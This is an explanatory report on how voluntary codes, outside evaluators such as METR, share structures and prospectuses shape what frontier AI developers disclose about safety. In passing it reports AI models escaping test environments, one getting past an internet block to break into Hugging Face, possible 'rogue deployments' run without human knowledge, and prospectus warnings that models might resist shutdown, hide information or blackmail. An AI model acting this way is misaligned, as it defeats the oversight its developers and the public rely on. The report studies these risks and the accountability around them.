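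Most large Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the EU code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. The European Commission promised to be lenient during the first year with signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have published any findings on signatories' compliance.

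### The US government's unpublished testing framework

The United States returned to voluntary commitments in 2026, after the Trump administration had mostly left developers alone. On 2 June the president signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order expressly rules out creating a mandatory license.

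A classified benchmark determines which models the order covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials finished the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, CBS News reported. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the procedures should be secret too. Unless the procedures are published, outsiders can't know what a participating developer has agreed to do or check whether it has done it.

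Outsiders may not see the results either. The government's testing center, CAISI, has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

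### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-page document also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, and the signatories promised to prevent such behavior. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

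The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length.

| Layer | What the company promises | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from hacking | The staff who run the controls, who report to the board committee |
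| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | The team, which reports to the board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The auditor, which reports to the board committee |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the staff and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any faults | The committee's members |

All the reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the committee to pass them on or gives the government a right to see them. The signatories declared that the arrangement would give customers and the public confidence that the technology was working as intended. But a company can comply in full without publishing any audit results, so the public would largely have to take this on trust.

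The auditor also has the narrow task of establishing whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are strict enough. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass its audit if those controls worked as designed.

Some of what the companies promised was already normal practice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the top developers already had similar safeguards, and that these sometimes failed. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. For most signatories, the main additions were probably the outside auditor and the board committee.

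In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The government could receive these reports without anyone else seeing them.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the task force agreed on some on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

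The deadlines make the accord considerably easier to check. It is now clear who must hire an auditor and by when, though the public will learn of the hiring only if someone announces it. The companies have to announce only the timetable for technical controls, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a board committee that meets in late January may be reviewing compliance with the help of an auditor who was hired a month earlier and has yet to report anything. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, as LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

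OpenAI has gone further than the accord requires. In November it announced agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would catch them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

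Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. No system card contains this methods information, and a few outsiders will now be able to use it to check safety claims. OpenAI also expects public reports to follow, though the accord doesn't require them.

The accord only partly explains the agreements. OpenAI said they also supported its White House commitments, but it had already worked with outside evaluators for years. California had also just sued the company, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit gave OpenAI good reason to invite inspectors in, regardless of what it had signed in September.

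### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some developers also make commitments in their own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds of danger and describes what the company will do when its models reach them. One threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because faster progress leaves less time to make new models safe.

Anthropic can write, interpret and amend this policy as it likes, so outside review matters more than it would for a code with several signatories. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that models would sabotage the company's work, and found the report's redactions justified on balance. METR (2026), published in May, was much more critical. It found that a risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed survey of how staff used the model.

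For METR's most detailed review, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

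METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of this number. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

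The estimate may be unreliable because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. In informal polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls little weight because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

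METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times given in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, because METR used private data to include models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders could not have made this correction from public information.

The public can't check METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left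 out, which is more than they know about omissions from most documents that AI companies publish.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the company's commercial interest and its safety argument favor hiding the same facts here, so an outsider can't tell which of them led to any particular redaction. The redacted evidence is safety information because it shows how quickly risks are growing, but it is also the most valuable kind of methods information.

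METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. The public version stated that AI was making research at Anthropic significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative if it had said "about two".

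In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed by the time of the November assessment. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models.

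METR's findings may have sped up that admission, but Anthropic was about to sell shares and had other reasons to settle the question in public. McCandlish had also promised an update on the policy on the day METR published.

Although evasive in places, the August report gave results for an unreleased model, including a score of 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic could have limited its reporting on models used only inside the company to confidential summaries for the state.

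Other developers have accepted some of the same scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026. They did so months before the accord asked them to. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

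### Whether codes speed up disclosure or delay it

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a code. The EU took more than four years from proposing its AI Act to applying the first duties to general-purpose models. The American accord had signatures, deadlines and its first audit agreements within about ten weeks. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that companies can adapt a voluntary arrangement as the technology changes, and can choose a competent auditor without waiting for the government to license one.

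Companies that sign a code may still be slow to disclose anything, as most of the White House signatories were about the security of their model weights. A developer that is free to choose its auditor can also pick one that is unlikely to embarrass it. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that a chosen reviewer can still be independent, but unlike a commercial auditor, METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies it reviews.

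Codes can also establish shared norms. Before 2024 only a few developers had a safety framework, and the Seoul deadline gave the others a reason to write one. The Frontier Model Forum then published technical guidance on implementing these frameworks. Lawmakers can later require what companies already do, as California did when it made frameworks compulsory. The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law.

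The most common complaint about voluntary codes is that their terms are too vague to bind anyone, and new codes continue to provide examples. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the developers that signed the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting with King Charles III. They promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The principles specify no act or date, so it would be difficult to show that a company had broken them.

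The Cato Institute's partial reply is that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise. That threat is credible for a specific promise, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, but much weaker for a promise of "robust" controls. The commission would have to prove that the controls fell short, and the best evidence would be in audit reports that only the board had seen.

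Free riders are a harder problem. A company that signs a code pays for audits and exposes its faults, while one that stays out can spend the money on a better model and still benefit if the public comes to trust the industry. Meta declined the EU code, and Microsoft and Amazon are outside the American accord. Defenders of the codes can answer that most of the leading developers signed and that refusing attracts attention. Meta's refusal was widely reported, but a year later the publicity had not changed the company's mind.

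Critics also worry that voluntary codes displace law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as the United States deciding to stick with self-regulation, and a government that can point to signed promises can more easily resist a bill. The history since 2023 is more mixed. The companies that signed the Biden commitments agreed to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues, and California, New York and Illinois have all since passed laws. Congress has not, but it might not have done so without the codes either. Signing the accord has not stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from discussing a law. Both published their views on how AI should be regulated shortly before the December deadlines, though they would naturally prefer a law that resembles what they already do.

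## Whether these channels reach unlisted and founder-controlled developers

Rule 14a-8 covers companies that have registered their shares with the SEC, which in practice means listed ones, so it gives nobody a vote at OpenAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. Anyone who wants to use ownership to get information from these companies has to go through an organization that already has a claim on them, such as a listed partner, a private investor, a pension fund or a bank.

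### Listed partners

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic that was worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A shareholder in any of these companies can file a proposal about the developer it has invested in, but the shareholder-proposal rule lets a company exclude a request it has no power to carry out. Amazon, for example, can't make Anthropic publish its test results.

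Shareholders could instead file a proposal asking Amazon what safety evidence it examines before offering Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. The public would learn how Amazon vets a model and perhaps what kind of evidence Anthropic supplies, though probably not the evidence itself. Among the best-known AI proposals, NLPC's at Microsoft came closest. Its supporting statement mentioned partners' use of data, but the report it requested was about Microsoft's own risks.

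The partners' financial filings have revealed more about these developers than any shareholder vote has. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 securities filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, when it was still unlisted. Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026 showed a $50.5 billion markup on its Anthropic shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had cut its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion, from which analysts estimated that OpenAI had lost roughly $12 billion in three months. These filings disclosed financial information because accounting rules require companies to report what their investments are worth, but the rules don't require them to report on safety.

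The partners themselves know much more. After studying these cloud companies' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Microsoft, a listed company with no controlling founder, was therefore entitled to methods information that no system card contains. But it wants to use those methods commercially, so it has as much reason as OpenAI to keep them secret.

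### Private investors, pension funds and lenders

Private investors get the information they negotiate for. In a typical American venture deal, the larger investors receive annual and quarterly accounts and a budget, and they may inspect the company's books. The company can usually withhold trade secrets, and the investors must keep what they learn confidential. Outsiders get this information mainly through leaks, as they did with OpenAI's revenue figures in October 2026.

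Shareholders of a Delaware company, listed or not, have a legal right to inspect certain records without having to negotiate for it. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. Since Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, it has mostly covered formal documents like board minutes. A shareholder who suspected that OpenAI's directors had ignored a safety warning could ask for the minutes of the meeting but would have trouble getting the test logs. Many start-ups ask employees to waive this right when they receive shares.

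Some pension funds invest in developers directly. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. More often, a pension fund puts money into a venture fund, which buys shares in the developer. The venture fund tells the pension fund what its holdings are worth and what fees it has charged, but it has little reason to pass on the results of a developer's safety tests, even if it has seen them.

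Journalists may not be able to get this information through freedom-of-information requests to public pension funds. California's public records law requires the state's public funds to disclose the amount they have invested in each venture fund, the returns and the fees, but it exempts information about the companies that the venture fund owns. Venture firms can also avoid investors who might reveal too much. In 2003 Sequoia Capital dropped the University of Michigan as an investor because the firm worried about Michigan's disclosure law.

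Mint's *Elon Musk’s control over SpaceX expands with super voting shares* reports that before SpaceX listed, pension officials from New York and California wrote a letter objecting to its plan to send shareholders' lawsuits to private arbitration. SpaceX kept the arbitration provision. The letter was about shareholders' legal rights and included no request for safety information.

Lenders want to know whether a developer can repay them. Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to provide accounts and report serious lawsuits, so a bank might hear of an AI accident once the victims had sued. Another leak of financial information came when xAI borrowed $5 billion in mid-2025, before it became part of SpaceX. Bloomberg reported, from terms shared with investors, that the company was spending about $1 billion a month.

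Banks could ask for more, as they already do for mines and dams. More than 100 banks have adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary code that requires borrowers on large, high-risk projects to assess environmental and social harm and publish at least a summary online. A similar code for AI would give lenders a common set of safety questions and make some answers public. It would work best on developers that depend on loans. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, so no single bank could demand much from it, although its future computing bills are several times larger.

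### What a listing adds

A developer that lists its shares must disclose material information to investors. Its new shareholders usually get votes too, but a company can sell shares with very few votes or none. Snap's public shareholders got none when it listed in 2017. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

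Statute requires companies to inform investors, so a prospectus is a regulatory channel. It still belongs in the comparison because developers choose whether to list, and investors demanded the fundraising terms that come with it. Shareholder voting is the non-regulatory part, and both Anthropic and SpaceX have given the public weak voting rights.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

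| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
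| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to shareholder proposals generally, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If everyone votes and p is the share of Class A votes in favor of a proposal, total support is 0.499p when the founders' company votes against it and 0.499p + 0.501 when it votes in favor. Even with every Class A vote, a proposal the founders' company opposed would get 49.9%, short of the 50% needed to pass. If only 80% of Class A votes were cast, all in favor, it would get about 44%, because the founders' number of votes doesn't change with turnout.

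The founders' company votes as a majority of its seven members decide, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The calculation changes if no majority agrees because, as Lichtenberg explains, the Class F share then copies the split among Class A votes. If a fraction p of Class A votes supports a proposal, total support is 0.499p + 0.501p = p, so the proposal needs just over 50% of Class A votes.

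If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side always has a majority, so this rule applies only if someone abstains or the number of members becomes even. If three founders voted in favor, three voted against and one abstained, public shareholders would have a real vote. A proposal backed by four founders would pass even if every public shareholder opposed it. Someone seeking disclosure from Anthropic should therefore try to persuade founders before fund managers.

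The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. After the offering, each has about 3.2% of these shares and 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. For the seven founders together, that adds about 11% to the 50.1%, so they can cast roughly 61% of the general votes if they all agree. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which will reduce the 11% but not the 50.1%. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

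At other companies, large minority votes work partly by threatening directors' seats. They can't do that at Anthropic, because the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trustees could replace their directors if the company hid something important, and those directors have wide access to its records. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But neither the trustees nor the directors have to publish what they learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, a formal power that outside shareholders lack.

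Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its outside shareholders have an unusual right under Delaware law to a statement at least every two years on how well it has served that purpose, with supporting facts. When Anthropic was unlisted, only its private shareholders were entitled to this statement. Now anyone who buys a share is, so in practice the public will be able to read it. However, the board chooses the goals and measures, so the statement could be very general.

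### SpaceX's terms

Outsiders have much less influence over SpaceX. Elon Musk controls 85.1% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and his control has no end date, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026). The holders of these shares also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nasdaq classes both SpaceX and Anthropic as controlled companies, which exempts them from some of its rules on independent directors.

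The table shows how much support a proposal would need from shareholders other than the founders to reach several important levels of overall support. It assumes that everyone votes and the founders cast all their votes against the proposal. The other shareholders then hold about 38.7% of the votes at Anthropic and 14.9% at SpaceX.

| Total support | Why it matters | Needed at Anthropic | Needed at SpaceX |
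|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Filer can try again after one vote | 13% | 34% |
| 15% | Filer can try again after two votes | 39% | Impossible |
| 25% | Filer can try again after three votes | 65% | Impossible |
| 30% | Glass Lewis expects the board to respond | 77% | Impossible |
| Over 50% | Proposal passes | Impossible | Impossible |

If Musk opposed a proposal at SpaceX, the company could therefore exclude it after its second vote, even if every other shareholder had supported it both times. Bruce Herbert, an investment manager, won 49% support for a proposal at Tesla, where Musk's shares carry one vote each. If 49% of SpaceX's shareholders other than Musk supported a proposal he opposed, the official result would be 7%.

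A shareholder proposal at SpaceX may never reach a vote. Manesh (2026), in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, expects other companies to imitate the bylaw by which SpaceX has opted out of such proposals. Even without the bylaw, Texas law may let SpaceX set much stricter thresholds for submitting proposals than the federal rule does. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* quotes Herbert as saying that SpaceX "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

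Shareholders normally enforce a company's duty to inform investors by suing when it misleads them. SpaceX requires its shareholders to take federal securities claims to arbitration and bars class actions, although many shareholders have too little at stake to bring a claim alone. A court case can also make internal documents public, whereas arbitration is usually private. Shareholders who want to sue the directors on the company's behalf must together own 3% of the stock, worth more than $53 billion at the offer price.

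Google and Facebook also had powerful founders when they listed, but unlike SpaceX they left shareholders free to sue in Delaware, as Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* points out. The SEC can still act against SpaceX if it misleads investors, and lawyers expect challenges to its arbitration rule, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Unless a challenge succeeds, SpaceX has most of a listed company's legal duty to disclose, but its shareholders can penalize it much less for neglecting that duty.

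### What Anthropic's prospectus made public

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 80 of the 261 pages in its main body covered risk factors and 48 described the business, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic warned that models might resist being shut down, hide information or do something resembling blackmail. These warnings reached many new readers, but Anthropic had already published research on such behavior.

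Anthropic's statements about AI-accelerated research were more informative. In an amendment on 2 November, the company wrote that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, but had not found that any current model had crossed it. It also admitted that it had not always noticed earlier accelerations promptly and might miss future ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. This is useful safety information because Anthropic's policy relies on the company noticing when it reaches a threshold.

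Eight days later Anthropic amended the filing again to state that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have prompted this. The coming sale of more than $80 billion of Anthropic stock may have too, because investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important fact.

Anthropic also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on terms lasting into 2029, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports.

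Anthropic's total computing bill is a kind of methods information, and Wan and colleagues had found the company unwilling to disclose much about its computing resources a year earlier. But readers can't tell from the total how many operations went into any one model, or how Anthropic divides its chips between training new models and serving customers. A rival can learn something from the figure when planning its own budget, but a researcher can learn very little from it about how Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.2.

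Securities rules evidently influenced what the public learned and when. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October prospectus, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. It filled in the table on 2 November. Its June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November, so it needed to add third-quarter figures before it could sell shares. No equivalent rule sets a date after which a developer's safety tests are too old.

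### Why material is not the same as important for safety

Under US law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh both how likely a possible event is and how large it would be for the company. Under this definition, harm to other people counts only to the extent that the company's shareholders would lose by it.

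Suppose a developer worth $1.1 trillion discovers that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1.1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. The share price may move by more than that in a morning. If the potential damage were ten times as large, the shareholders' expected loss would be the same.

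Small incidents can also matter more for safety than for shareholders. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police cost Anthropic almost nothing, so an investor could reasonably ignore it, but a safety researcher would want to know why the model sent it and why nobody noticed for two months.

The problem is worse when the AI developer is part of a large corporate group. California's AI law, SB 53, treats damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic, but a $1 billion loss from a Grok failure would be less than 0.06% of SpaceX's value at listing. SpaceX's investors also have its rocket and satellite businesses to consider.

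Harm to outsiders can become financially material to a company later, when a court or regulator makes it pay. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who had wanted more information earlier turned out to have a financial reason for it, but children had already been exposed to the risk by the time its cost was clear.

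A large pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster that damaged the economy would hurt it even if the developer's shares were a tiny part of its portfolio. The fund therefore has good reason to want safety information that an investor in the developer alone would ignore. It can ask for that information but can't insist on it, because the legal test of materiality covers only what matters to investors in that particular company.

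Companies also tend to describe risks in general terms, because a broad warning protects them from lawsuits while revealing little. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and considerably played down the danger. In its warning about shutdown, Anthropic says it considers such behavior possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### OpenAI

OpenAI isn't subject to any of this yet. In September 2026 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Greg Brockman, its president, expects it to be ready to go public in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Whether or not the delay helps safety, it postpones the prospectus, in which OpenAI would have to describe its risks under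 threat of legal liability.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can demand more information than any other shareholder. It appoints and can remove the company's directors, and it held about 26% of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a foundation safety committee would oversee the company's models and could stop a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

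This is strong but private access to safety information. When the company restructured, almost all of the foundation's directors were also company directors, so a committee that wanted to publish an embarrassing finding would need the support of people who ran the business. The two attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promises, which makes this arrangement closer to regulation than to a voluntary code.

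Investors have the most leverage just before they invest. OpenAI has been seeking about $30 billion from SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and others, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. These investors could make a safety report a condition of investing. But $30 billion would buy only about 2% of the company, and an investor that insists on a report may lose its place to one that doesn't. Once investors own shares, they are also unlikely to publish anything that would lower the shares' value.

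SoftBank is listed in Tokyo, and Japanese law lets shareholders who have held 1% of the votes, or 300 voting units, for six months put a proposal on the agenda. They could ask SoftBank what it checks before financing OpenAI, but its founder, Masayoshi Son, owns about a third of the company and strongly supports the investment.

### Developers outside the United States

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Its shareholders can't use Rule 14a-8 because the SEC exempts foreign companies like Alibaba from its proxy rules. A partnership of senior Alibaba managers also has the right to nominate most of the board.

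Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish prospectuses. Zhipu is incorporated in mainland China, where shareholders with at least 1% of a company can add a proposal to the agenda of its shareholder meeting. That threshold is much lower than the 3% that Texas allows companies to require, but it still excludes nearly all individuals. Both companies had joined the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, but neither had published a framework by the February 2025 deadline.

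Mistral is unlisted, but its largest outside investor is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which bought about 11% of it in 2025 and got a seat on its strategic committee. ASML is listed, so its shareholders could ask questions about Mistral, much as Amazon's could about Anthropic. Under Dutch law, ASML's shareholders would need 3% of its shares, worth billions of euros, to put an item on a shareholder meeting's agenda.

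DeepSeek is harder to reach through its owners. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, built it with money from his hedge fund, so for its first years it had no outside investors to satisfy. But it publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them without its permission. In 2025 the US testing center CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards and found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

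Publishing a model's weights doesn't disclose the training data, the company's internal tests or what happened before release. It also gives buyers less leverage, because nobody has to sign a contract to use a free download.

DeepSeek added details about training data and safety to its paper on the R1 model after reviewers for the journal *Nature* commented on it. The version published in September 2025 gave R1's additional training cost as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on. *Nature* could refuse to print the paper, although it had no legal power over DeepSeek and no stake in it. This method works only for developers that value academic recognition, and the leading American companies now seem to need that recognition less.

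### Which channels reach which owners

Journalists and customers can put pressure on a developer whoever owns it, and their influence depends more on what the company sells and how much it cares about its reputation. Anthropic's founders can ignore a shareholder vote but still have to persuade banks and hospitals to buy Claude. Governments have to use their buying power lawfully. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, according to AllMind. An agency may still refuse to buy a model whose developer won't provide test results, but the ruling makes it riskier to punish the developer in other ways.

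Voluntary codes also apply to any company that signs them, whatever its ownership. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it joined 16 other Chinese companies in making a domestic set of safety promises in December 2024. The table gives estimates of how much force each channel has, and includes securities law, which is a legal duty, for comparison.

| Channel | Widely held: Microsoft, Amazon | Listed, founder-controlled: Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic, SpaceX | Unlisted, outside investors: OpenAI, Mistral | Founder-funded, open-weight: DeepSeek |
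|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Moderate | Moderate; weak at SpaceX | Moderate; weak at Mistral | Weak, but outsiders can test the models |
| Shareholder proposals | Moderate; a majority is possible | Weak; close to none at SpaceX | None directly; weak through listed partners | None |
| Buyers' conditions | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, because the models are free |
| Voluntary codes | Moderate for companies that sign | Moderate for companies that sign | Moderate for companies that sign | Weak |
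| Investors' and lenders' contracts | Weak | Weak once the company has raised its money | Moderate before a funding round, but private | Weak |
| Securities law | Strong for material facts | Strong for material facts; weaker enforcement at SpaceX | None directly; some financial facts through partners | None |
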